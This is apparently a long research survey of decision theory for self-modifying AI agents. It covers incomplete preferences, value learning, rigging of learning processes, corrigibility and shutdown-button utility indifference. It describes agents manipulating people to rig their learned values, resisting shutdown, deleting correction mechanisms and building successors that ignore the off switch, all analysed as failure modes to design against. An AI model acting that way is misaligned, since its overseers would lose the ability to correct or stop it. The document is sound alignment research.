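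The ultra choice depends on when the agent makes it, but not on the order of offers. A foresighted agent that gains the ability to rewrite itself before the first toss makes tea its permanent goal. If it gains the ability after a toss lands tails, with another toss to come, it makes coffee its permanent goal. The agent that starts with an even mix of the two goals and deletes its patch so that it can serve the tray makes that mix permanent.

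An agent with the learning patch has nothing to fix, because it already follows the best policy by its underlying function.

Armstrong therefore proposes asking what an unstable design would turn into, instead of dismissing it for being unstable. Some unstable preferences have properties that designers want. For example, certain alternatives to expected utility resist Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts money from an agent by promising an enormous reward with a tiny probability. If the stable version kept that resistance, designers could try to build that version directly.

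### An agent that aims for the middle

In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong describes a class of agents that can rewrite themselves without turning into expected utility maximisers. These agents maximise $f(E(U))$, where $E(U)$ is the expected value of a utility function $U$, and $f$ is a function that rises in some places and falls in others.

In his example, $f$ is 1 if the expected utility is strictly between 4 and 6, and 0 otherwise. The agent has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. Chance removes one of them, with equal probability for each, and the agent chooses between the other two. A policy that involves no randomness has to name a choice for each of the three possible pairs, so there are eight such policies:

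| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| **0** | **5** | **10** | **5** |
| **5** | **10** | **0** | **5** |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |

Only the two policies in bold succeed, and both are intransitive. The first chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. The other six policies rank the actions in a consistent order. Changing any one choice in a bold policy moves the average by at least 5/3, which takes it out of the range.

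The agent could also choose at random from whichever pair it gets. This policy also averages 5, so it succeeds. For an expected utility maximiser, choosing at random can be optimal only if every other policy is equally good, and here they are not. This happens because $f$ applies after the averaging. Taking 0 for certain scores 0, and so does taking 10 for certain, but tossing a coin between them scores 1. An expected utility maximiser never prefers a lottery to all of its possible results. If $f$ applied to each result before the averaging, the agent would maximise the expected value of $f(U)$, which is ordinary expected utility with a different utility function. The coin toss would then score 0.

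This agent doesn't need to rewrite itself. It can wait to see which action is missing, take the 5 if it's there, and toss a coin if it has to choose between 0 and 10. A maximiser that valued only the 5 could behave the same way, but it would be equally willing to take the 10 whenever the 5 was missing. That would raise the average to 6.67, which the first agent can't accept.

Armstrong points out that this stability depends on the particular numbers. If the actions are instead worth 0, 4 and 11, the two intransitive policies still average 5, and the six transitive ones still fall outside the range. But if the agent waits and then has to choose between 0 and 4, it can't get an expected utility above 4. Every option then scores 0, so it may as well take the 0. If it averages 5 from each of the other pairs by randomising, its overall average is 3.33, which is a failure when judged from the start.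 An agent that could rewrite itself in advance would install a policy that was sure to average 5, such as one of the intransitive ones. It would have good reasons of its own to make this change, but would still not be an expected utility maximiser.

Nobody can run a money pump on the intransitive version as long as it faces only one choice. If a dealer could lead it through a cycle of trades, it would have to include those trades in its average, and it might then need a different policy.

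People worry that a maximiser will choose an extreme plan with side effects they never thought of, and restricting expected utility to a moderate range is meant to rule out such plans. Armstrong objects that the agent can still choose an extreme plan and bring its expected utility into the range by following the plan only with some probability. To get an expected utility between 0.8 and 1, for example, it could pursue a plan worth 1 with probability 0.9 and do something useless the rest of the time.

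### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. In Armstrong's terms, it maximises $g(E(U))$, where $g$ is 0 below some threshold $c$ and 1 at or above it. Because $g$ never falls as expected utility rises, the policy with the highest expected utility is always acceptable to a satisficer, which is therefore free to turn itself into a maximiser. The agent that aims for the middle, by contrast, may count that policy as a failure.

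A satisficer has no need to become a maximiser. One that is content with four cups of tea could rewrite itself to make as much tea as possible, or to make exactly four cups and spend the rest of its time on chess. Armstrong says that satisficers could converge to very different kinds of behaviour "in an essentially unconstrained way". A designer who chose a satisficer because it seemed less dangerous than a maximiser would have no guarantee that it would remain a satisficer.

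### Preferences with gaps

Armstrong calls the completeness axiom "trivial" in his argument about money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disagrees in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that an agent could have incomplete preferences without ever losing anything because of them, and that no theorem shows otherwise.

He distinguishes indifference between two options from a *preferential gap*. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever one gains an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function can represent such a gap, because the album would have to be worth the same as the egg and also the same as the egg plus a dollar, although the person prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

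Thornley reviews the theorems that writers on AI have cited to show that any agent other than an expected utility maximiser will pursue *dominated* strategies, meaning ones that are worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker offers bets that guarantee a loss, constrain the agent's probabilities rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive the expected-utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked both completeness and continuity.

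A critic in the discussion replied with a short theorem of his own. It assumes that the agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any possible world to any other. If nobody can profit by moving the agent through a series of worlds and back to the first, its preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. The critic agrees that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. They agree on most of the mathematics, but the critic thinks it unreasonable to expect an informal summary of a theorem to mention every assumption, while Thornley thinks this one was too important to leave out.

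Thornley credits Ruth Chang with a money pump against incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent prefers ten cups of tea to nine but does not rank ten cups of coffee against either amount of tea. It may swap ten teas for ten coffees, and then swap the coffees for nine teas. However, its preferences don't require it to make either trade. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It can then accept the coffees, but it can't swap them for nine teas, because it has already turned down ten.

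This resembles Armstrong's unlosing agent, which also remembers what it gave up. But the unlosing tea-lover has to refuse coffee when it wants coffee, whereas Thornley's agent never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own choices. It gives up an option only if it can later get something that is not worse, so it always has a permitted choice. Suppose it gave up A because it could later get C, which is not worse than A, and the rule then made it choose C over a better option, B. The rule forbids only options worse than what the agent gave up, so B would have to be worse than A. By transitivity, C would then be worse than A too, which contradicts the assumption that it is not.

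### Whether an agent would fill its own gaps

Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that an agent with gaps has something to gain by rewriting itself even if nobody is exploiting it. They model the agent as two people, John and David, who must share a pizza and can each veto any exchange. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
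|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. In a simple case, they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, and get one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. With their vetoes, they keep what they have, which is worth 1.5 on average to John and 2 to David. If they sign a contract beforehand to give up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which is worth 2 on average to John and 2.5 to David.

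A full contract won't always suit both of them. If they start with anchovy 80% of the time, David's expected utility is 2.6 with the vetoes and only 2.2 without them. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise, so that John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/4. They still end up with anchovy 80% of the time, but the other 20% of the time they get pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's expected utility rises from 2.6 to 2.8, and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

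Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind in its preferences will tend to fill them by a contract, a commitment or self-modification, and that only a utility maximiser would have no further improvements to make. They present this as an outline of an argument and admit several problems with it. In their example, John and David may disagree about which offers are likely, and the value of a pizza may change as the time left for trading runs out. John and David also ignore the future whenever they consider a trade but think ahead when they sign the contract, which is odd.

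The last problem seems to be the serious one. An agent that plans ahead doesn't need the contract. Before it knows which pizza it will have, it can compare four plans: accept both offers, refuse both, accept only the first, or accept only the second. Refusing both is worse than accepting both by John's function and by David's, so the agent rules it out. Between any two of the remaining plans, one is better by John's function and the other by David's, so the agent may follow any of the three. Whichever it picks, it never has to act against its preferences, because accepting an offer across a gap is always allowed. It therefore gets the improvement without closing the gap. Wentworth and Lorell's argument has more force if something outside the agent does the planning. They suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process might set a short-sighted agent's preferences.

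Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) defends gaps in preferences with a set of proofs. It builds on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, only that preferences contain no cycle with at least one strict preference. Petersen adds a rule for choosing over time. At each point, the agent may pick any plan its preferences make acceptable, unless it strictly preferred another of those plans at an earlier point.

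With this rule, an agent that knows its options never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Petersen proves this for naive and foresighted choosers, and it holds for resolute choosers almost by definition. The dealer could exploit the naive tea-lover because the replacement patch changed the tea-lover's preferences, whereas Petersen assumes that an agent's preferences stay the same over time. The result also holds under uncertainty, although for naive choosers the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

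Petersen then considers whether an agent that follows the rule would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, a worry he calls trammelling. For example, an agent that has given up ten teas for coffee must now choose coffee over nine teas, although it started with a gap between them. Petersen and Eric Chen reply by distinguishing what the agent may do from what it happens to do. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

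This reply works only if the agent knew about its later options when it made its plan. For cases where new options surprise the agent, Petersen proves a limit on trammelling. If the options fall into separate classes and the agent can compare options only within a class, its choice always remains arbitrary between at least as many options as there are classes. For example, an agent that can compare different amounts of tea, and different amounts of coffee, but never tea with coffee, will always have at least two such options, the largest amount of each.

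A critic in the discussion of the post thinks that the reply about the mule answers the wrong question. Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to build an agent that will let people switch it off. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one position of the off switch or is exactly indifferent, and a slight change in the payoffs would end the indifference but not a gap. But according to the critic, Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. It might plan to make sure that someone presses the switch, or that nobody does, and then resist anyone who tried to interfere, so it would be little help to an operator that the agent could have picked the other plan.

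The two sides are describing the same agent. Any single run of its behaviour fits some utility function, because in each case it chose one thing over another. The gap in its preferences appears only across many runs. The agent sometimes picks coffee over either ten or eleven teas and sometimes picks the teas over coffee, but it never picks ten teas over eleven. Petersen's results show that an agent can avoid losses without becoming a maximiser. The critic's objection still stands on one point, because the results don't show that an agent with such gaps would be safe to switch off.

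Gaps in preferences also raise the question of how such an agent would treat a patch whose result depends on a coin toss. Francis and Gustafsson discuss two principles in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of outcomes it likes better. Statewise maximality permits an agent not to prefer one gamble to another if it is certain not to prefer the first gamble's outcome to the second's. Suppose one patch leads to eleven teas on heads and eleven coffees on tails, while another leads to ten coffees on heads and ten teas on tails. Stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer the first patch, but statewise maximality permits it not to, because whichever way the coin lands, the patches give different drinks and the agent can't compare them. One can model John and David together as an agent that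 checks the average of every utility function in a set. Such an agent will follow stochastic dominance here and delete the second patch in favour of the first.

### How much the prediction would tell us

Money pumps have trouble supporting other axioms as well as completeness. According to Riley Harris's summary, the philosopher Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* rejects three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility.

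Continuity is a problem for the second claim. Suppose an agent refuses any chance of scalding someone, however small, for more tea. It will give up a cup of tea to remove the risk, whether that risk is 10% or one in a billion. Many people would find this excessive, but the agent gets something it wants each time, so nobody has led it into a sure loss. The first claim depends on which situations the agent is likely to face. Fixing a weakness takes effort, and an agent has little reason to protect itself from a series of trades that no one will offer it.

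The third claim fails if the utility function can depend on anything, because any behaviour then fits some utility function. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026), a forum post, applies this point to predictions about dangerous AI. It argues that an expected utility maximiser can care about the states it passes through and the actions it takes, as well as the resources it ends up with. A trading program that valued both profit and not lying to its customers would maximise expected utility as strictly as one that valued only profit.

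The post claims that such agents can in theory be as competitive as one likes. That depends on how often the actions they avoid are profitable. If the best honest trade earns 99 and the best dishonest one earns 100, the honest program gives up 1% of the profit it could have made. If the figures are 50 and 100, it gives up half, and a less scrupulous competitor may drive it out of business.

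## Revision rules that an agent has reason to keep

An agent has a reason to keep a revision patch when its later versions will serve its present goal better with the patch than without it. The learning patch in the drinks example meets this condition. Researchers have proposed several general designs that aim for the same result. Some fail because the agent still removes the patch. In others, the agent keeps the patch but interferes with the learning.

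### Dewey's value learner

In Dewey's 2011 design, as LessWrong describes it, a rule gives each possible utility function a probability based on the history of the agent's actions and observations. In simplified notation, the agent chooses

$$\arg\max_a \sum_h P_1(h \mid e, a) \sum_u P_2(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

Here $e$ is what has happened so far, $a$ is a possible next action, and $h$ is a complete history, from the agent's first step to its last. $P_1$ represents the agent's beliefs about which history will follow. $P_2$ represents what counts as evidence about the goal, which *Learning What to Value* calls for designers to supply. The inner sum scores a whole history under each candidate function, weighted by that candidate's probability given everything in the history, including observations the agent hasn't made yet. If the agent hears "tea" later in a history and then makes ten cups of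 it, the signal gives tea a weight of 0.9, so the cups score 9.

The agent therefore judges an action by the weights it will have afterwards. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* argues that a value learner has to do this to behave sensibly. Scoring the future by its later function led Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent to install one that was always satisfied. According to the post, a value learner can't gain this way because its weights come from an abstract rule, not from the contents of its memory. If it overwrote its memory so that every drink got full marks, the overwriting would be one more event in the history, and $P_2$ would still weight tea and coffee by the evidence about which is wanted.

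This protection depends entirely on $P_2$. Armstrong points out in a footnote that Dewey's paper doesn't distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent. The formula attaches weights to histories, which the agent's actions partly determine. It doesn't require $P_2$ to track a fact settled before the agent acted.

### Rigging the answer

Suppose the agent can make a customer either 10 cups of tea or 30 cups of coffee. Each cup earns a point if it is the drink the customer wants, and the agent thinks the customer is equally likely to want either. It can ask an honest question, which reveals what the customer wants, or a leading question, which the customer always answers with "coffee".

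The honest question is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20. The value of the leading question depends on $P_2$. If the designers wrote $P_2$ to treat whatever the customer says as right, coffee has probability 1 after the answer, and the question is worth 30. If $P_2$ accounts for the fact that the customer would have said "coffee" anyway, the probability stays at one half. The agent then makes 30 cups of coffee that the customer has an even chance of wanting, so the question is worth 15.

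| | Scored by the future verdict | Scored by present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest question | 20 | 20 |
| Leading question | 30 | 15 |
| No question | 15 | 15 |

An agent that scores by the future verdict would give up as many as ten points to ask the leading question instead of the honest one. It also has a good reason to keep its learning rule, the patch $P_2$, even though it learns nothing from it. If the designers offered to replace $P_2$ with a version that ignored answers to leading questions, the agent would expect to ask the honest question from then on. Under its present rule, it values that future at 20 and a future with $P_2$ at 30, so it would refuse.

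Armstrong calls this behaviour motivated value selection and suggests several ways a capable agent might do it. The agent could choose whom to ask, or wait until they were tired. People tend to judge pulling a lever to divert a train onto someone differently from pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that was supposed to generalise from simple examples could present whichever version of this trolley problem led to the values it wanted. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

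An agent may also avoid a question because it already knows the answer. In Armstrong's example of an agent split between one cake and three deaths, suppose the agent knows it will be told "cake" if it asks. Asking is then worth 1, because it will bake one cake and value it fully. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to have someone confirm that cake was right.

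Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics rules out both kinds of behaviour. The leading question, for example, violates it by moving the expected probability of coffee from 0.5 to 1. His stronger condition requires the same conservation given any fact. An agent that also meets this condition, and judges its later actions by its later values, gains nothing by steering the process. It will ask about its values only when the answer could improve its actions, and if it couldn't affect the world, it wouldn't care how its values changed.

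Designers may want more than this, at least early on, when the agent has the most to learn. But Armstrong warns that adding a bonus for learning upsets the balance. An agent that valued being sure of its goal might avoid anyone likely to contradict what it had already heard, since being contradicted would make it unlearn something.

### Influence without rigging

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turns these conditions into general definitions. It defines a learning process as a rule that gives each complete history a probability distribution over reward functions, which serve here as utility functions. The process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with does not depend on its policy, and *riggable* otherwise.

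The stronger property is being *uninfluenceable*. Let an environment $\mu$ be a full specification of how the world responds to the agent. A process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, and the agent learns about its reward function only by learning which environment it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

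The agent can affect how much it learns about $\mu$, but not which $\mu$ is true. Such a process passes the conditional-expectation test.

Their running example is a child who doesn't know whether to value becoming a banker or a doctor, and who will adopt whatever the first parent it asks tells it. Banking is easier, and pays 10 if banking is the goal, while medicine pays 1 if medicine is the goal. The same rule falls into a different class depending on what the child believes about its parents:

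| The child's beliefs | The learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but it doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

When the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world. When the child knows that they disagree, it chooses its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. In the middle case, the odds are even whichever parent it asks, so it can't shift the average result. But in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain that banking is right if it asks its mother, and that medicine is right if it asks its father. No rule $\eta$ can make both conclusions correct in the same world.

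An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will determine its colour and goal. On heads it plays white and wants white to win, and on tails it plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the agent can flip a switch that swaps the goals but not the colours. The chance of wanting white to win is one half with or without the switch, so the process is unriggable. The agent flips the switch because it will then want its opponent to win, and losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. This violates Armstrong's stronger condition, because *given heads*, the switch changes the probability of wanting white to win from 1 to 0.

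Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. This is only limited reassurance, because the uninfluenceable process can involve learning about a goal that nobody intended. To find an equivalent uninfluenceable process for the child with independent parents, they have to suppose that the right goal is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function when both parents would say "banker", and an even mix of the two when the parents would disagree. After any single answer, these goals average to the correct function, so the child behaves as though it were learning about a fixed goal.

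Riggable processes can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is right, and the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher by either goal, with 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of certain sacrifice. They also show that, for any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabeled so that the agent makes one.

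### Learning what someone would have said

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal in terms of what would have happened without the agent's interference. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what that reward is. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the reward itself. An agent told to maximise what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on can still write in it, but learns nothing about the goal from what it wrote. In the drinks example, the designers could define the right drink as the one the customer would have named in reply to an honest question, and the leading question would drop from 30 to 15.

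The paper tests this in a small simulated grid. The agent starts with money one step to the north and a stethoscope one step to the south. The father stands one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east, and each step costs 0.1. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and stays evenly split if it asks neither. A counterfactual agent has the goal its mother would have named if it had gone straight to her. Both learn by trial and error, over 1,000 runs of training for each setting. These are the values of the policies they settle on:

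| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own score | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and unknown | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same but unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to its mother to hear an answer it could have predicted, because only an actual answer counts. In the second, it doesn't ask and takes the money, since half of 10 is more than a doctor can earn. In the third, it asks its father because he is nearer, and half the time he gives the wrong answer.

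Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To prevent rigging, designers using this method have to settle most of the details in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. That leaves little room to correct the process if they get a detail wrong.

### Whose values, and when

These designs look for one correct answer, but what people value changes over time, and an agent could be the cause. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, handles this with a utility function of three arguments:

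$$u(h_m, h_x, h)$$

The function gives the value of the history $h$, its last argument, to the people living at the moment $h_x$, its middle argument. The agent estimates this value by simulating those people with a model it learned from the history $h_m$, the first argument.

Hibbard describes the designers' choice of moment for $h_x$ as a dilemma. If each action is judged by people as they are just before it, the standard keeps up with humanity, but the agent can learn that its later scores rise when it makes people easier to please. If the agent instead compares all its options by the values of people at a single date, which its program moves forward from time to time, changing people no longer helps it. But moving the date is a loss by the values of the current date, so the agent may delete that step as it would any other replacement patch.

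Hibbard chooses the first option and adds a check. The agent compares how people before one of its actions would have rated a stretch of history that followed it with how people after the action rate the same stretch. Suppose people before a coffee campaign would have rated the following year at 6, and people afterwards rate it at 9. The history and the model are the same in both ratings, so the difference of 3 measures how much easier to please the campaign made people. An action that fails the check gets a value of 0.

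Hibbard offers three versions of the check. The strictest forbids an increase at any later date, another forbids a positive average difference, and the third forbids a rising trend in the differences. If the differences are 3, −1 and −2 at three successive dates, the action fails the strictest version and passes the others. None of the versions distinguishes manipulation from education, because someone who comes to like coffee by drinking a good cup may also rate the year higher.

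The check applies to past actions, and the agent uses the scores of those actions to predict the value of future ones. Whether it will avoid new ways of altering people depends on how well its model generalises. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will avoid them, but he thinks it may be possible to estimate the probability.

### The limit of a sequence

Skalse and Shovelain avoid choosing a date by defining the goal as the end point of an idealised process of reflection. The process produces a sequence of utility functions $U_1, U_2, U_3, \dots$, and the agent's permanent goal is to maximise their limit:

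$$U_\infty = \lim_{i \to \infty} U_i$$

In their example, each round of the process runs a group of emulated human brains for a number of subjective years. The brains can talk to each other and consult a copy of the internet while they work out what people want. They then pass their best guess, with notes, to the next round. The process only serves to specify $U_\infty$. Nobody has to run it, and the agent can look for information about $U_\infty$ in any way it likes.

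The limit is a mathematical fact, so it works like the envelope that someone filled in an hour ago. An agent with this goal would want to learn about $U_\infty$, but not through actions that score poorly under it, so Skalse and Shovelain expect it would not run unethical experiments to find out what is ethical. It would keep its options open while it was uncertain, and would resist any change that made it stop aiming at the limit.

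They concede several problems. The agent has to reason about the result of a computation far too long to carry out, so it needs a good way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. The method seems to require a high level of intelligence from the start, and they don't know how to apply it to a system that begins below that level and improves. Someone also has to specify a process whose limit exists and is the right one. If the emulated brains switched between tea and coffee forever, the process would have no limit and the agent would have no goal.

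The process must also contain the information needed to find $U_\infty$ from the beginning. If the answer depends on facts about the human brain that nobody has discovered yet, the process can't reach it. Skalse and Shovelain consider letting the process trigger new experiments or surveys, but the agent could then influence the results, which brings back the problem of an envelope that the agent can write in.

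A commenter on the post objects that the hard part of the problem is now hidden inside the process, and that uncertainty might cripple an agent because $U_\infty$ could in principle be anything. The first few functions in a sequence don't mathematically constrain its limit, so the agent would need some other reason to think that early guesses were close to it. Skalse and Shovelain anticipate part of this objection, noting that the process doesn't need to be efficient or practical to run, which may make it easier to specify than a working method for learning values.

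### When a value learner stops listening

An agent keeps a good learning patch because it expects to learn from it. That reason weakens as the agent learns. After two "tea" signals, the agent is about 98.8% sure that tea is wanted. A third signal of "coffee" would only lower this to 90%, so the agent would make tea whatever the third signal was. If no more signals will follow, the third is worth nothing to the agent.

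If the agent's probabilities are right, ignoring the last signal is also best for the customer. The designers worry that the probabilities might be wrong, for example because the "tea" signals come from a faulty microphone or because the customer wants cocoa, which isn't on the list of candidates. The designers would then want to tell the agent to stop, but it would treat the instruction as one more weak piece of evidence about whether the customer wants tea or coffee.

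*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that an agent's uncertainty about its utility function may not keep it open to correction, because the agent can learn only about what its rule treats as uncertain, and the mistake may be in the rule itself. In the paper's deliberately simple example, designers build an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect to stop it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent has an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but when it starts to drug people it will still resist being switched off, because that would reduce satisfaction as the designers defined it.

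Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must also not manipulate or deceive them, should repair safety measures that break or at least report the damage, and must preserve their ability to correct it when it builds new systems or modifies itself. They argue that penalties for deception don't produce such an agent, because an agent that stands to gain from misleading its programmers will look for a way that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

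### Making the agent indifferent

A patch that lets outsiders change the goal is a replacement patch, so a realistic agent will normally try to remove it. An indifference method corrects the agent's utility function so that the agent neither gains nor loses when the goal changes. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, begins with a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore proposes making the AI indifferent to the detonation.

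His 2015 paper on value selection extends the idea to changes of goal. The agent currently maximises $u$, and a signal tells it to maximise $v$. The signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. If it gets through, the agent's utility becomes

$$v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u)$$

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. Here $u \to v$ means that the signal got through and $u \to u$ that the device blocked it. The second term takes away what the agent expects to achieve by its new goal, and the third gives it what it would have expected to achieve by the old one.

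After heads, the tea-lover with the coin-toss patch makes ten cups of tea and scores 10. After tails, it makes ten cups of coffee and scores 10 − 10 + 10 = 10. Keeping the patch is therefore worth 10, the same as removing it, so the agent would no longer give up even one cup of tea to remove it. It would also gain nothing by rigging the toss, because even if it could make 30 cups of coffee, it would score 30 − 30 + 10 = 10. Once its goal has changed, it tries to make as much coffee as it can, because the two correction terms are constants by then.

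Armstrong proves that such an agent acts purely on $u$ before the change and purely on $v$ after it. As a result, just before a switch to coffee, the tea-lover would destroy all its coffee beans to make one more cup of tea, because the correction would make up for the lost coffee. Armstrong says that indifference requires this, though it may still be undesirable. The agent also plans as though its goal would never change. Suppose its goal will switch at noon, and it can either make ten cups of tea in the morning or wait and make eleven in the afternoon. It waits, even though it will no longer be interested in tea by then.

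### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues examine an indifference method in a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and a function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function $U$ that satisfies five conditions:

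1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button or cause anyone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises $U_N$.

Simply switching from $U_N$ to $U_S$ when someone presses the button doesn't work. If the agent expects 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, it will pay to stop people pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it will pay to make them press it, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm them. The programmers could set both at 10, but the balance would be lost as soon as the agent's prospects changed, for instance if it won a lottery. Soares and colleagues therefore let the correction depend on the agent's first action, $a_1$. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility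 is $U_N$. If somebody does, it is $U_S + f(a_1)$, where

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1]$$

The agent now obeys the button, and before it learns whether anyone has pressed it, it behaves exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser that believes nobody will. It won't pay anything to change the probability of a press. But for the same reason, it won't pay anything to make sure that the systems it builds obey the button. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery respond to the button would cost it one point of $U_N$. With invented numbers:

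| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| $U_N$ if nobody presses | 9 | 10 |
| $U_S$ if somebody presses | 0 | −100 |
| Correction $f$ | 9 | 110 |
| Total if somebody presses | 9 | 10 |

The correction makes up for the whole loss of 100, so the agent prefers the dangerous machinery even when someone presses the button. Everitt and colleagues showed that realistic agents install only successors that serve their present function, but this gives no protection, because successors without the button serve that function better. Armstrong acknowledges that his own agent might likewise not preserve the machinery for updating its values. The tea-lover is now indifferent between keeping and deleting the patch, so it will delete the patch if running it reduces its utility even slightly. Arbital's *Utility indifference* includes a stronger requirement in its definition,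 that the AI should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself.

The method also gives the agent an incentive to manage the news by tying the button press to bad outcomes. Suppose $U_N$ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected value of $U_N$ given no press is then 10, and the correction gives the agent the same amount when the arm presses, so it builds the arm. More generally, it could take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed.

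Soares and colleagues think that calculating the expectations differently might remove this second problem. The agent would estimate how well things would have gone if nobody had pressed the button, rather than how well they go in the cases where nobody does. They see the problem with successors as harder, because the refund that causes it is central to the method. It also isn't clear how many resources an agent *should* devote to preserving the button. An agent that put this above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a later forum post, stresses that the paper's results follow directly from maximising expected utility and don't depend on anything peculiar to shutdown buttons.

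### An agent that protects its own correction

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, replies that the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour is partly due to the model. Soares and colleagues place the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can change it, so the agent never has a reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world and makes the agent realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. He also calculates the correction differently:

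$$f_c = V_N - V_S$$

Both terms apply from the moment someone presses the button. $V_N$ is what an agent with the normal function would achieve from that state of the world, and $V_S$ is what an agent with the intact post-button function would achieve. If the agent has let its post-button function become corrupted, its successor will achieve less than $V_S$ by the original standard, but the correction still subtracts the full $V_S$, which is roughly why the agent protects the function.

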